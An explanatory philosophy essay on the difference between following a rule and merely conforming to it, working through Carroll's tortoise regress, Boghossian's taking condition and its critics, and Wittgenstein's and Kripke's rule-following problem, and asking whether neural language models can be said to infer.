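# Following a Rule or Merely Conforming to It: Carroll's Regress, Kripke's Sceptic and Inference in Neural Networks

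## Carroll's tortoise and the difference between following a rule and conforming to it

Philosophers distinguish between following a rule and merely conforming to one. Someone who adds up a bill does what the rules of arithmetic prescribe, and seems to do it because of those rules. A stone falling from a tower also moves as a formula describes, but nobody thinks the formula plays any part in the fall. Explaining this difference is an old problem in the philosophy of mind, language and logic. It matters especially for reasoning, because a person who draws a conclusion from premises seems to be following rules of logic. The problem now extends to neural networks, computer systems whose behaviour comes from training on examples and not from instructions a programmer wrote.

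Discussion of it often starts from a comic dialogue. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a three-page note in the philosophical journal *Mind* for April 1895, brings back the runners of Zeno's paradox, the ancient argument that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise with a head start. Carroll was a logician as well as the author of *Alice in Wonderland*. In his version Achilles has won the race and is sitting on the Tortoise's back, and the Tortoise has him write down a scrap of reasoning from Euclid:

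- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet that if A and B are true, Z must be true, and he challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant the missing conditional. The Tortoise grants it at once, on condition that it is written in the notebook as a further premise, C. Achilles admits that someone could still accept A, B and C and not accept Z, though such obtuseness would be "phenomenal", so he asks the Tortoise to grant D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When Achilles then announces that Logic will compel the Tortoise to accept Z, the Tortoise replies that whatever Logic is good enough to tell him is worth writing down, and the next conditional becomes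 E. When the narrator returns months later, the notebook is nearly full, and they have reached step one thousand and one, with several million to come.

None of these additions helps Achilles, and a little notation shows why. Read as plain conditionals, with "∧" for "and" and "→" for "if … then", the new premises are:

- C = (A ∧ B) → Z
- D = (A ∧ B ∧ C) → Z
- E = (A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ D) → Z

D cannot be false. If A, B and "if A and B, then Z" all hold, Z holds too, whatever the three letters stand for. So D is a truth of logic, as is E, and adding a truth of logic to a list of premises never changes what follows from the list. If Z already follows from A and B, as Achilles and the Tortoise agree that readers of Euclid will grant, C adds nothing either. If Z did not follow from them, C would be a real addition, but the Tortoise would still have to infer Z from A, B and C. Each premise he adds makes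 the list longer, and he still has to infer Z from it.

### The rule is not a premise

Most philosophers draw the lesson that a rule of inference is a way of getting from premises to a conclusion, not one more premise. Modus ponens, the best-known example, permits the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Anyone can turn it into a sentence ("if P, and if P then Q, then Q") and add that to the premises, but getting from the premises to "Q" still takes a rule. In Douglas Hofstadter's words, which the forum post *Created Already In Motion* quotes, the Tortoise takes whatever Achilles considers a rule and "immediately flattens" it "into a mere string of the system". Modern logic deliberately separates a formal system's axioms, which are formulas, from its rules of inference, which permit someone to write down a new formula given earlier ones. Without rules, nobody could prove anything beyond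 the axioms.

A person who merely believes the sentence corresponding to modus ponens may lack something that a reasoner who has the rule possesses. Carroll's regress doesn't show what that something is.

Gilbert Ryle offered an answer in his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945). He replaces the Tortoise with a slow pupil, who is more troubling because he is sincere. The pupil understands the premises and the conclusion but fails to see that the conclusion follows from the premises. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. He learns this and recites it, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. As Ryle puts it, "He considers reasons, but he fails to reason." Ryle makes the same point about a bad chess player who has learned by heart every maxim a good player could give him. The maxim he needs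 may not occur to him when he needs it, and if it does, he may not see that it applies, or how.

Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference is an ability, a case of knowing how, rather than having an extra piece of information. People show this ability when they make valid inferences and when they avoid, spot and correct bad ones. They needn't be able to state the rule, since people made good arguments before Aristotle wrote any logic down. A pupil can also know many formulas and still argue badly.

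Ryle calls it a shuffle to say that the good reasoner knows the formula implicitly. Even if he did, a fool could know it implicitly too and still fail to use it. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, makes a similar objection to theories that appeal to a preconscious mechanism, since saying that the mechanism applies the rule correctly does not explain how anything comes to apply a rule correctly. She also warns that Ryle uses "knowing how" as a technical term for the ability to act intelligently without consulting maxims, whereas in ordinary English "knowing how" and "knowing that" are often interchangeable. In her example, a puppy has learned to sit on command, and one can say that he knows how to sit when told or that he knows he should, without crediting him with two kinds of knowledge.

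In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), Peter Winch, a philosopher in Wittgenstein's tradition, read Carroll's story as showing that learning to infer is learning to do something, and that explicit statements about which propositions imply which others cannot replace it. He extended this point to every human activity that has rules. Even with a complete manual for such an activity, readers would still need to know how to apply it.

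The case of the pupil is a strong objection to the idea that reasoning always involves consulting further truths. Ryle's positive account is less substantial. "Know-how" is a good name for what the pupil lacks, but using that name doesn't settle whether the ability consists in a state of the reasoner's mind, a pattern of tendencies, a history of training or membership of a community that corrects its members. Ryle remarked that he had met no successful attempt to solve Carroll's puzzle, and in the next line he offered his own diagnosis of it.

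### A dissent: the regress never starts

A minority view holds that there was no difficulty to solve. Simchen (2023), in *Rules and Self-Citation*, argues that a premise licensing a step from the whole list ought to cover the whole list, itself included, whereas the Tortoise's C covers only A and B. Suppose Achilles had instead written, "if A, B and this very premise are true, Z must be true." If the Tortoise accepts this premise but refuses to accept that Z must be true if everything on the list is, he contradicts himself, because he is refusing to accept what he has just accepted.

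Simchen acknowledges that self-referring conditionals are dangerous. If Z is "the moon is made of green cheese", the reasoning known as Curry's paradox proves Z from A and B alone. He therefore offers a safer version with two new premises, neither of which mentions itself. Each is the conditional "if A, B and the other new premise are true, Z must be true". Whatever follows from some of a set of premises also follows from all of them. A Tortoise who denies that Z follows from all four premises must therefore deny that it follows from any three, and so reject both of the new premises he accepted.

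Simchen rejects the obvious reply that the Tortoise accepts the premise as a truth but not as a guide to what he does. The reply draws on Ryle, who wrote that "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed", and on the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, for whom a rule "is lived, not described"; Simchen quotes both. He can find no content in the distinction between the two kinds of acceptance. He argues that accepting as true that a licence covers one's own step just is treating the step as licensed, in the way that accepting that a ship bears a certain name is treating the ship as so named. On this view, someone who recites the licence and then ignores it hasn't accepted it as true.

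On Simchen's own account, a rule represents behaviour as having a certain pattern, and people use such representations to explain, predict and teach. A rule need not be part of the behaviour it represents, just as a drawing can represent how a machine moves without being one of the machine's parts. The rule for addition, for example, leaves open whether someone adding 57 to 68 should begin with the tens or the units. On this view, no regress arises over how a rule becomes part of behaviour, and why the Tortoise fails to conclude Z is a question about his psychology.

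This removes the threat that no inference is ever legitimate, but it helps less with the case of the pupil. The self-citing premise leads a Tortoise into contradiction only if he denies that Z follows. If he grants that Z follows but never comes to believe Z, he contradicts nothing, and Simchen allows that this kind of failure remains possible. We therefore still need an account of what happens when a thinker does make the step. Simchen's view also raises a difficulty, because if rules are never at work in behaviour, something other than the part a rule plays must explain how a person adding up a bill differs from a falling stone.

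### Inference, conforming and following

An argument is a set of propositions, one of which is marked as the conclusion. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, uses an example about rain: it rained last night; if it rained last night, the streets are wet; so the streets are wet. This is an argument even if nobody ever thinks it through. An inference is a transition in which a thinker comes to accept a conclusion on the basis of premises. A woman makes one when she remembers the rain and concludes that the streets are wet. If she had instead looked out of the window and seen the puddles, she might have believed all three propositions without inferring the conclusion from the premises.

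Inference in this sense is personal, meaning that the whole thinker does it. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, give the example of someone looking for lost keys who thinks they are in either the bag or the jacket, and that they aren't in the jacket, and so concludes that they are in the bag. They contrast this with subpersonal processing, which goes on in a person's parts or subsystems. For example, the visual system works out depth from small differences between the images in the two eyes, and the person sees the depth without working it out. Personal inference can also be fast. Boghossian points out that the inference that the streets are wet is quick and nearly automatic, but he still counts it as a conscious and voluntary act of the person.

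To conform to a rule is to behave as the rule prescribes, whatever the cause. To follow it is to behave that way because of the rule, and each theory has to explain what "because" means here. Suppose three respondents see a card that reads "2 + 3" and all answer 5.

- A calculator displays 5 because its circuits pass current in a certain way. A rule for addition did figure in its history, but in the designer's mind.
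- A pigeon pecks the key marked 5 because pecks at that key, with that card in view, have brought it grain. Had the trainer rewarded pecks at 7, it would peck 7.
- A student writes 5 because she has added two and three.

All three conform to the rule for addition. The student seems to follow it as well, though a student who copied 5 from her neighbour would merely conform. A student can also follow the rule without conforming to it. If she forgets to carry a digit in a longer sum, she gets the wrong answer while trying to add, and the answer counts as a mistake only because addition was her rule. The stone, by contrast, cannot fall incorrectly. Sellars allowed for mistakes like the student's when he wrote that a rule can live even in behaviour that violates it.

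Each of the three respondents is disposed to answer 5. A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can have one that it never shows. A glass packed in wool is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. One family of views holds that following a rule is nothing more than having the right dispositions.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network that produces text. The network is in effect a very large calculation, and its weights are the numbers that determine the output for a given input. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. Developers train the network by running it on an enormous quantity of text, comparing its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifting the weights slightly to make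 that token more probable. Further training adjusts the same weights to make answers that people or automatic checks rate highly more likely. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the context changes. The context is the text given to the model, including the user's prompt, and whatever the model has written so far. To write a reply, the system repeatedly picks a next token, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps become part of the context, so they can affect the answer. Engineers call running a trained model "inference", but this usage doesn't establish whether the model infers in the sense defined above.

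When asked for 2 + 3, such a model writes 5. It gives that answer because of its training, as the pigeon does, but it can also produce a tidy explanation of how to add. No programmer put the rule for addition into the model, whereas the calculator's designer built that rule into the calculator. Whether the model follows the rule depends on two questions on which theories of rule-following disagree.

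One question is what makes a transition an inference. The student might believe that the streets are wet because she takes the rain to support that belief, because a suitable causal process links her two beliefs, or because long habit makes one thought call up the other. Philosophers disagree about which of these would count as inferring. The other question is what determines which rule someone is following. The student has done a limited number of sums, and they all fit both addition and quus, a function Saul Kripke invented that matches addition for small numbers but differs from it for larger ones. For it to be true that she has been adding all along, something about her or the people around her would have to make it true.

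## The view that inferring requires taking the premises to support the conclusion

Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, described inferring as judging something to be true because we know that other truths justify it (quoted in Valaris, *What Reasoning Might Be*). As an account of what makes a transition an inference, this is too narrow, because it excludes reasoning from a false premise and reasoning from premises that don't support the conclusion, both of which are common. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, therefore replaced knowledge of a justification with something that can be mistaken. He proposed that anyone who infers something must take the premises to support it, and must draw the conclusion "because of that fact". He calls this the taking condition.

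The condition has two parts. The woman who remembers the rain and concludes that the streets are wet must take the rain to support that conclusion, and she must draw the conclusion partly because she takes the rain to support it. Someone could accept the first part but deny that her taking the rain as support explains anything, on the ground that she takes it that way only in virtue of having reasoned from the rain to the streets.

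McHugh and Way reject the condition. They point out that it is substantive only if taking is a kind of representing. People can treat a thing in ways that would be appropriate only if it had some feature, without representing it as having that feature. A dog that trots across a frozen pond treats the ice as thick enough, perhaps without representing anything about thickness. McHugh and Way accept that whoever infers treats her premises as supporting her conclusion, so they would not object to the condition if taking were only treating.

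### Reasons for accepting the condition

Boghossian's best-known argument concerns a habitual depressive. Whenever this man thinks that he is having so much fun, he goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought's content leads it to cause the second directly. Boghossian still calls this an association, because the fun isn't the man's reason for believing that there is suffering, so nobody could criticise the belief for resting on it. According to Boghossian, the man isn't inferring because he doesn't take the fun to support the conclusion.

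Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the case is under-described. On the natural reading, the depressive already believes that the world is full of suffering, and the thought of fun merely brings this belief to mind. That would explain why he isn't inferring, without any appeal to takings. If he instead forms the belief afresh each time, it is less clear that he is merely associating thoughts. He might be making a bizarrely irrational inference, and Boghossian sets no limit in advance on how irrational an inference can be.

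Smithies also considers a version of the case in which the depressive does take his fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and this sets off, by association, the belief that he is the King of Spain. He hasn't inferred that he is the King of Spain. Smithies argues that if the same states had set off the belief about suffering, again by association, the depressive wouldn't have inferred that either. The taking has to produce the conclusion in the right way, not through what philosophers call a deviant causal chain. Boghossian concedes this in a footnote to his 2012 paper. McHugh and Way reply that once we know what the right way is, it will probably exclude the original depressive too, and then we won't need the taking to explain why he isn't inferring. The example is good evidence that inference needs more than causation that depends on content, but it doesn't show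 that the extra requirement is a taking.

Boghossian also argues from responsibility. We call people hasty or biased when they reason badly. Valaris contrasts this with misreading a facial expression, which is more like suffering an illusion, because the workings of the system that reads faces are hidden from us. Boghossian contrasts reasoning with digestion, which can go well or badly without anyone being to blame, except indirectly. He concludes that inferring must be an action. The thinker aims to work out what else she has reason to believe, and taking the premises to support the conclusion gives her a view about how to do that.

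McHugh and Way agree that people infer with an aim, though they think the aim is more plausibly to find out what is true. They deny that acting with an aim always requires a belief about the means. If it did, every inference would depend on earlier practical reasoning about how to achieve its aim, and that reasoning would have its own aim and depend on still earlier reasoning, without end. Smithies adds that we hold people responsible for beliefs they haven't inferred. We blame someone who, without good reason, ignores what is in plain view, yet Boghossian doesn't require her to take appearances to support her belief. Boghossian explains that when the sky looks blue, the appearance already has the content of the belief that it is blue, whereas a premise and a conclusion differ in content. Smithies accepts this difference but sees no reason why it should make a taking necessary for inference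 and not for perception.

The argument that has proved hardest to answer starts from G. E. Moore's observation that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd to assert, although it could be true. In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, Hlobil describes an analogue for reasoning, in which someone draws a conclusion and adds that the inference is not a good one. McHugh and Way's version is "p, so, q; but p does not support q". In their example, someone infers from her horoscope, which promised great things, that she will pass a test, while judging that horoscopes don't support such conclusions. Hlobil holds that making an inference while judging it to be bad is either impossible or seriously irrational.

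He thinks this is why the taking condition seems so plausible. When we try to imagine a counterexample, we picture someone who infers without taking her premises to support her conclusion. She ought to be able to judge that they don't support it, but then she would be in the same absurd position as the woman with the horoscope. It is also puzzling why that position is absurd, because two judgments can contradict each other when each has a content, but an inference is something a person does, and it isn't obvious how that can conflict with a judgment. If inferring involved a taking, the taking would have a content for the judgment to contradict.

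McHugh and Way reply that it is just as odd to say "p, but I have no reason to believe p". This can't be because whoever believes p also believes that she has reason to, since that second belief would require a third, and so on. So a state of mind can be plainly irrational without containing a hidden belief that contradicts another. They accept that someone who infers q from p is committed to p's supporting q, meaning that it would be irrational for her to deny this or suspend judgment about it. But people are committed to many things they have never thought about, including unnoticed consequences of their beliefs. Hlobil disputes this explanation of the oddity. Even if he is right, the oddity supports only the claim that the thinker takes her premises to support her conclusion, not the claim that she draws the conclusion because of this. Hlobil sets that part of the condition aside.

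Boghossian also argues from inferences that seem impossible. Nobody can infer in one step from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic, to Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians over three centuries to prove. He explains this by saying that nobody can directly take the axioms to support the theorem. But as McHugh and Way object, that impossibility itself needs explaining, and whatever explains it may explain the impossible inference directly.

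### What a taking could be

The obvious candidate for the taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion. A detective who infers from fingerprints on the weapon that the butler did it would then believe that the fingerprints support the butler's guilt. If that belief were irrational, it is hard to see how the inference could be rational. Yet he seems to need to infer the belief itself from the fingerprints and some general principle about fingerprints and weapons, and this inference would need its own taking. Boghossian calls this the ingress regress, because it concerns how anyone gets into a taking state. The egress regress, as he calls it, concerns how the taking then leads to the conclusion. If the belief about support works as one more premise, the detective has to keep adding premises, as Achilles does in his notebook.

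Hlobil (2019), in *Inferring by Attaching Force*, adds an argument about testimony. The mathematician G. H. Hardy once told Srinivasa Ramanujan that he had come in a cab with the dull number 1729. Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number expressible as the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways:

1729 = 1³ + 12³ = 9³ + 10³

Suppose Ramanujan inferred this in a single step from the cab's number, and then told Hardy that the premise supports the conclusion. If a taking were just a belief, Hardy would now have the taking he lacked and could make the same one-step inference. Hlobil finds that incredible. Hardy can reason from two premises, the cab's number and what Ramanujan told him, but that is a different inference. The argument depends on the reader sharing Hlobil's reaction. In a footnote to *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, Wright (2013) had asked whether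 a conclusion someone accepts on such testimony is inferential, and left the question open.

Another candidate is an intuition, a conscious state in which something seems true. Boghossian (2018) says that someone who reasons by modus ponens has a vivid intellectual impression that whenever premises of that form are true, the conclusion must be true. On this view an intuition, like the way something looks, can justify a belief without needing justification itself, so the ingress regress does not start.

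Hlobil objects that intuitions don't commit people firmly enough. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who knows about the illusion can rationally believe that the lines are equal while they still look unequal. Likewise, it should be possible to have the intuition that p supports q while rationally judging that it doesn't. But it is always irrational to infer q from p while judging that p doesn't support q.

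Valaris makes a different objection with the case of Tom, who believes on superstitious grounds that certain spots on a face are a demon's mark and foretell death. Tom sees such spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. It seems to Tom that the spots support his conclusion, and they do, because they are a sign of advanced disease. His belief is still unjustified. According to Valaris, this is because Tom has no justification for taking the spots as evidence, so a taking must be a state that can be justified or unjustified, unlike a seeming.

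Both objections count against the view that a taking simply is an intuition. Boghossian's 2018 position is slightly different. He describes takings as belief-like states, and he holds that people can enter the most basic ones only through intuition, never through testimony or inference. Such a state might commit the thinker as a belief does, and Hardy could not get it from Ramanujan's testimony. Hlobil considers a similar view, on which the taking is a belief based on an intuition. He doesn't refute it, but he objects that the more complicated the requirement becomes, the more its defender has to explain why inferring should require it.

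Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, looks for something less intellectual. Psychologists have found signals that let people monitor their own mental processes without having to think of them as mental processes. Shea calls this monitoring procedural metacognition. In one type of experiment, participants judge whether a cloud of moving dots is drifting left or right and then report their confidence, which is a broadly reliable guide to their accuracy. People also have a "feeling of knowing", which predicts whether they can recall a piece of information.

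Some related work on reasoning uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. The more strongly the first answer feels right, the less further thought people give the problem. Valid conclusions also seem to feel more right than invalid ones, although the feeling depends largely on how easily the answer comes to mind.

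Shea proposes that a similar feeling, a "feeling of reliability", attaches to the step from premises to conclusion. He asks readers to compare two valid arguments. The first is that if the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom; it is green at the top; so it is red at the bottom. The second is that if the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom; it isn't yellow at the bottom; so it isn't blue at the top. Most people find the first smoother. Experience adjusts the feeling, so a pattern of inference that has led someone into contradictions comes to feel less safe. A thinker can have this feeling without having a concept of support or reliability.

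Shea acknowledges that the feeling of reliability is a hypothesis that extends the evidence from experiments on reasoning, which measured confidence in conclusions, not in the steps leading to them. The feeling also doesn't do everything Boghossian wanted a taking to do. On Shea's account, the premises trigger both the feeling and the disposition to draw the conclusion, so the feeling isn't the source of the disposition, though it affects how strongly the thinker relies on that disposition. Shea allows that a depressive might sometimes really infer the suffering from the fun, with a feeling of low reliability. So the feeling alone can't separate inference from association, and he leaves open whether it is part of what makes a transition an inference.

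Hlobil proposes that taking the premises to support the conclusion is the same act as inferring the conclusion from them. To judge that it is raining, he argues, is to relate to the thought of rain in a particular way, which he calls attaching doxastic force to it, rather than to entertain the thought and also believe that it is true. Similarly, to infer is to attach "inferential force" to a whole argument, premises and conclusion together. Someone who does this will feel a rational tension if she comes to believe that the premises have nothing to do with the conclusion, even if she lacks the concept of support. Hlobil also claims that she cannot believe the premises, attach inferential force to the argument and yet fail to believe the conclusion. Because a taking of this kind isn't a belief, testimony can't transmit it. No regress arises either, since the taking is not a state added to the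 inference.

If taking the premises to support the conclusion just is inferring it, the taking can't also lead the thinker to infer, so this account gives up Boghossian's claim that she draws her conclusion because of the taking. McHugh and Way had warned against making "taking" another name for whatever distinguishes inference from causation. Hlobil says more than that about inferential force, but much of what he says restates the facts he wanted to explain, and the rest is an analogy with judging. Kietzmann (2018), in *Inference and the taking condition*, also denies that the taking is a separate belief. He treats it as an aspect of believing a conclusion on account of an inference.

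### Children, animals and unnoticed reasoning

If inferring requires representing support, a thinker with no concept of support can't infer. Smithies describes a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!", and a dog that fetches a ball when a familiar person is at the door. Both seem to know who is there, and it is hard to see how they could know it without inferring it. Neither is likely to have a concept of evidence.

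Boghossian treats children and animals differently. In his example, Jack is playing hide-and-seek and sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree. Jack reasons that she wouldn't have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, so she must be behind another. Boghossian counts this as inference. He points out that children understand "so" early, and he conjectures that they acquire a general notion of one thing following from another along with the distinction between appearance and reality, at about three or four. He says he doesn't know the empirical literature. The toddler at the door is, in any case, younger than three or four.

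He excludes animals, the visual system and machines because he ties inference to responsibility. He doubts that an animal could have done otherwise in the sense responsibility requires, and when a machine goes wrong we blame, at most, its designers, builders or users. When we say that animals or machines infer, we may be describing only transitions that are sensitive to content. Smithies replies that this argument proves too much. We don't hold toddlers and dogs responsible for what they do, but nobody concludes from this that they don't act for reasons. They do act for reasons, but they can't reflect on them.

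Smithies thinks the condition also fails for adults. Suppose a man hears that rain is forecast and concludes that his friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride. He may think consciously both of the rain and of his friend's habit of cancelling when it rains, or only of the rain, with the habit as background knowledge. Or he may go to bed wondering what his friend will do and wake up knowing. He need not have considered whether his premises support his conclusion in any of these cases. In a passage Smithies quotes, Boghossian suggests that a thought that suddenly strikes someone as true is an intuition caused by past experience rather than the conclusion of an unconscious inference. Smithies answers that the man wouldn't know the ride was off unless he knew about the forecast and his friend's habit, so this earlier knowledge is part of what makes his new belief knowledge, and not merely its cause.

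Boghossian answers that in quick, conscious inferences the taking is tacit. People learn to operate a phone by following explicit instructions. Later they do it while thinking about other things, but the instructions still guide them, and they try to recall the instructions when something goes wrong. Takings could guide reasoning in the same unnoticed way.

Smithies objects that Boghossian stopped the regress of justification by appealing to a vivid impression that the conclusion follows, but to cover quick inference he needs a state that doesn't show up in consciousness, which a vivid impression does. The phone example suggests a reply. Someone might once have seen clearly that a form of argument works and kept the justification after the insight became tacit. That could be true of an adult who has thought about arguments, but it is less convincing for Jack, who may never have had such an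 insight.

### Wright's proposal to drop the condition

Wright argues that the condition leads to a regress whatever content the taking has. If the content is general, for example that one may draw a certain kind of conclusion from a certain kind of premises, the thinker has to apply it to the particular case, which seems to take another inference. If the content concerns only the particular case, the thinker needs a new taking for each new inference. People can make any number of new inferences of the same form, and it is hard to see how they could produce a taking for each except by inferring it from something general.

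Wright thinks the only way out is for some states to guide thought without the thinker having to reason from them. Boghossian later offered as an example a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right, and who acts on this intention without inferring anything. Smithies objects that the player hits a backhand because he believes the ball is coming to his left, and that the step from his conditional intention and this belief to the stroke has the form of an inference, even if he has no time to think it through. Wright had already drawn a different conclusion, that if some proper movements of thought don't require the thinker to take one thing to support another, ordinary inference could be one of them.

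He therefore suggests that a thinker infers q from p when she accepts p and moves to accept q for the reason that she accepts p, with no desire among her reasons. He compares this with action. If a woman wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge, that explains why she goes to the kitchen, and we needn't add that she regards her desire and belief as good reasons. Nor does she follow a rule telling her to do what she thinks will satisfy her desires. If she regularly failed to act in that way, we would have no grounds for crediting her with those desires and beliefs. Wright thinks that basic rules of inference are related to thought in the same way. People mostly conform to them because anyone who didn't would not count as having the beliefs in question.

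Wright admits that this proposal has trouble with bad reasoning. Children and some adults regularly reason that if it has rained, the streets are wet; it hasn't rained; so the streets aren't wet. Conforming to this invalid pattern can't be a condition of having beliefs, so Wright still has to explain what makes it inference. He also doesn't explain what it is to accept something for a reason. Hlobil adds that the proposal only relocates the puzzle Hlobil raised, because it doesn't explain why it should be irrational to act for a reason one judges to be bad. These are real gaps, but Boghossian doesn't explain what it is to draw a conclusion because one takes the premises to support it, either. Smithies points out that if Boghossian may leave that notion unanalysed, his opponents may too.

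### What the condition would require of any system

To infer in Boghossian's sense, a person, animal or machine must represent its premises as supporting its conclusion. This representation must be personal, not subpersonal. It isn't enough to behave as one would if the premises supported the conclusion. The representation must also help produce the conclusion in the right way. A justification the thinker puts together afterwards wouldn't meet this requirement, since people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in what they did. Boghossian also requires that the thinker be trying to find out what it has reason to believe, and have enough control over its reasoning for us to hold it responsible.

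McHugh and Way have a weaker requirement. The thinker need only be committed to the claim that the premises support the conclusion, so that it would be irrational to reject that claim while keeping the inference. Evidence of this commitment is much easier to find than evidence of a taking. If the woman with the horoscope stops expecting to pass her test once a friend persuades her that horoscopes are no guide to tests, she shows that she is sensitive to this sort of criticism, but not that a thought about support led her to expect a pass in the first place.

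## The regress against explaining rule-following by intentions

Someone who infers by modus ponens seems to accept a rule and draw her conclusion because she accepts it, much as a chess player castles because she accepts the rules of chess. This suggests that, in general, a person follows a rule rather than merely conforming to it when she accepts the rule and acts because she accepts it.

In *Epistemic Rules*, Boghossian (2008) illustrates the account with someone who adopts the rule of answering every email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. She follows the rule when her acceptance of it is her reason for replying. If a malicious scientist who accepted the rule had programmed her brain to send instant replies, she would conform to the rule without following it. Her acceptance must therefore rationalise the reply, meaning that it makes replying sensible from her point of view, but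 it needn't justify the reply. A gambler who bets on black after a long run of reds may be following a bad rule, but given that rule his bet makes sense. Boghossian allows that a calculator follows the rule for addition in a less demanding, subpersonal sense, since the rule built into it explains its answers although it has no reasons for them.

An intention is the obvious candidate for what accepting a rule consists in, because intentions can be general. The intention to answer every email promptly covers emails that nobody has written yet. Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, attributes this view to Wright's earlier work and agrees that it describes the email case well. He sets aside Kripke's doubt about how a finite mind could intend one definite rule. He argues that a problem remains even if the intention has exactly the right content. He finds this problem in section 219 of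 Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where Wittgenstein imagines a rule whose meaning already settles every future step and asks, "how would it help?"

### The regress on a wet morning

The problem arises when the account covers rules of inference as well as rules about email:

1. To follow a rule is to accept it and to act on that acceptance.
2. To accept a rule is to have a state, such as an intention, that represents what the rule requires in general.
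3. Each situation is particular, so acting on the rule takes an inference from the rule to what it requires here.
4. Every inference is itself a case of following a rule, namely a rule of inference.
5. So the person must also accept that rule of inference, and must infer what it requires here.
6. This further inference follows a rule too, which she must accept and apply by yet another inference, and so on without end.

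The woman who remembers last night's rain concludes that the streets are wet. Her rule is modus ponens, which we can phrase as an instruction: if you believe P and believe that if P then Q, conclude Q. The account requires her to make the following inferences.

- **The original inference.** It rained. If it rained, the streets are wet. So the streets are wet.
- **The inference that applies modus ponens.** Whenever I believe P and believe that if P then Q, I am to conclude Q. I believe that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet. So I am to conclude that the streets are wet.
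- **The inference that applies the rule used in that one.** Whenever I accept an instruction to do something in certain circumstances, and those circumstances hold, I am to conclude that I should do it. I accept such an instruction, and its circumstances hold. So I am to conclude that I am to conclude that the streets are wet.

She has to make each inference to make the one above it, so she never gets as far as choosing her shoes. The same rule serves from the third inference onwards, and she may have accepted it long ago, but each application concerns a new case and needs its own inference. Wright (2012), in *Replies Part I*, points out that the inferences all have different conclusions, so finishing one never finishes another. Following a rule becomes a "supertask", an infinite series of tasks that no finite being can complete.

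Wright finds a further regress in the same account. The woman replying to her email must judge that this message needs an answer before she can apply her rule. If every rational judgment came from following a rule, that judgment would need a rule with its own condition, and she would have to judge that this condition held, which would take yet another rule. Wright gives the example of the rule "If in pain, then assent to 'I am in pain'", which a person can use only if she can already tell that she is in pain. Swindlehurst, in *Blind Rule-Following and the Regress of Motivations*, discusses a related argument by Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss that rules cannot guide all belief formation.

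### A premise, an inference or an interpretation

Each step in Carroll's dialogue adds another premise to the argument for the same disputed conclusion, whereas each step in Boghossian's regress requires another inference, with a new conclusion.

Boghossian also thinks the two arguments have different targets. He reads Carroll's as a challenge to justify modus ponens, whereas his own applies equally to invalid rules, since a person who reasons badly also has to apply her rule to the case at hand. This contrast depends on how we read Carroll. Ryle's slow pupil doesn't doubt that modus ponens is a good rule, and his difficulty is much closer to Boghossian's problem.

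In Wittgenstein's regress, each step adds another interpretation. Suppose someone explains what she means by "plus" with an instruction: count out one heap of marbles, count out another, push them together and count the lot. Kripke's sceptic replies that she has used "count" only finitely many times too, so perhaps it never meant counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that a general instruction is as open to deviant interpretation as the word it was meant to explain. Any further explanation would use more words, and the sceptic could reinterpret those too. In section 201 Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it.

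On Kripke's reading, this regress concerns which rule a person is following. Wright connects it with the question of how someone who has already grasped a rule can tell what it requires in a particular case. Boghossian likewise thinks Wittgenstein was asking how a general content could guide anyone without further rules, even when its meaning is not in doubt. The two questions need separate answers. If a person's intention could fix the meaning of "plus" beyond any reinterpretation, that would answer the sceptic about "count", but the person would still have to apply the rule to 68 and 57.

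### Which assumption to give up

If the argument's four assumptions are all true, nobody follows any rule. Boghossian considers accepting this conclusion but finds it unstable. He thinks that a person who reasons deductively has general reasons for her steps, so giving up rule-following would mean giving up deductive inference, and the argument against rule-following is itself a series of deductive inferences. He borrows Kant's phrase "antinomy of pure reason" for the resulting position, in which we must make sense of rule-following but cannot.

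Some philosophers object that the account is too intellectual, and would move the acceptance of rules from the person to her subpersonal systems. Boghossian replies that the regress continues if the subpersonal state still represents the rule, because a subpersonal inference then has to apply it. Wright agrees that subpersonal systems are no better at supertasks than people are. The move can help only if it also changes how the process works. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, propose such a change, with rules built into the architecture of a cognitive system so that the system can obey a rule without consulting a representation of it. *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* uses a similar mechanism to defend the view that rule-followers act on intentions. The mechanism responds to the structure of what the intention represents, and the resulting movement of thought counts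 as inference because it belongs to a practice of inferring.

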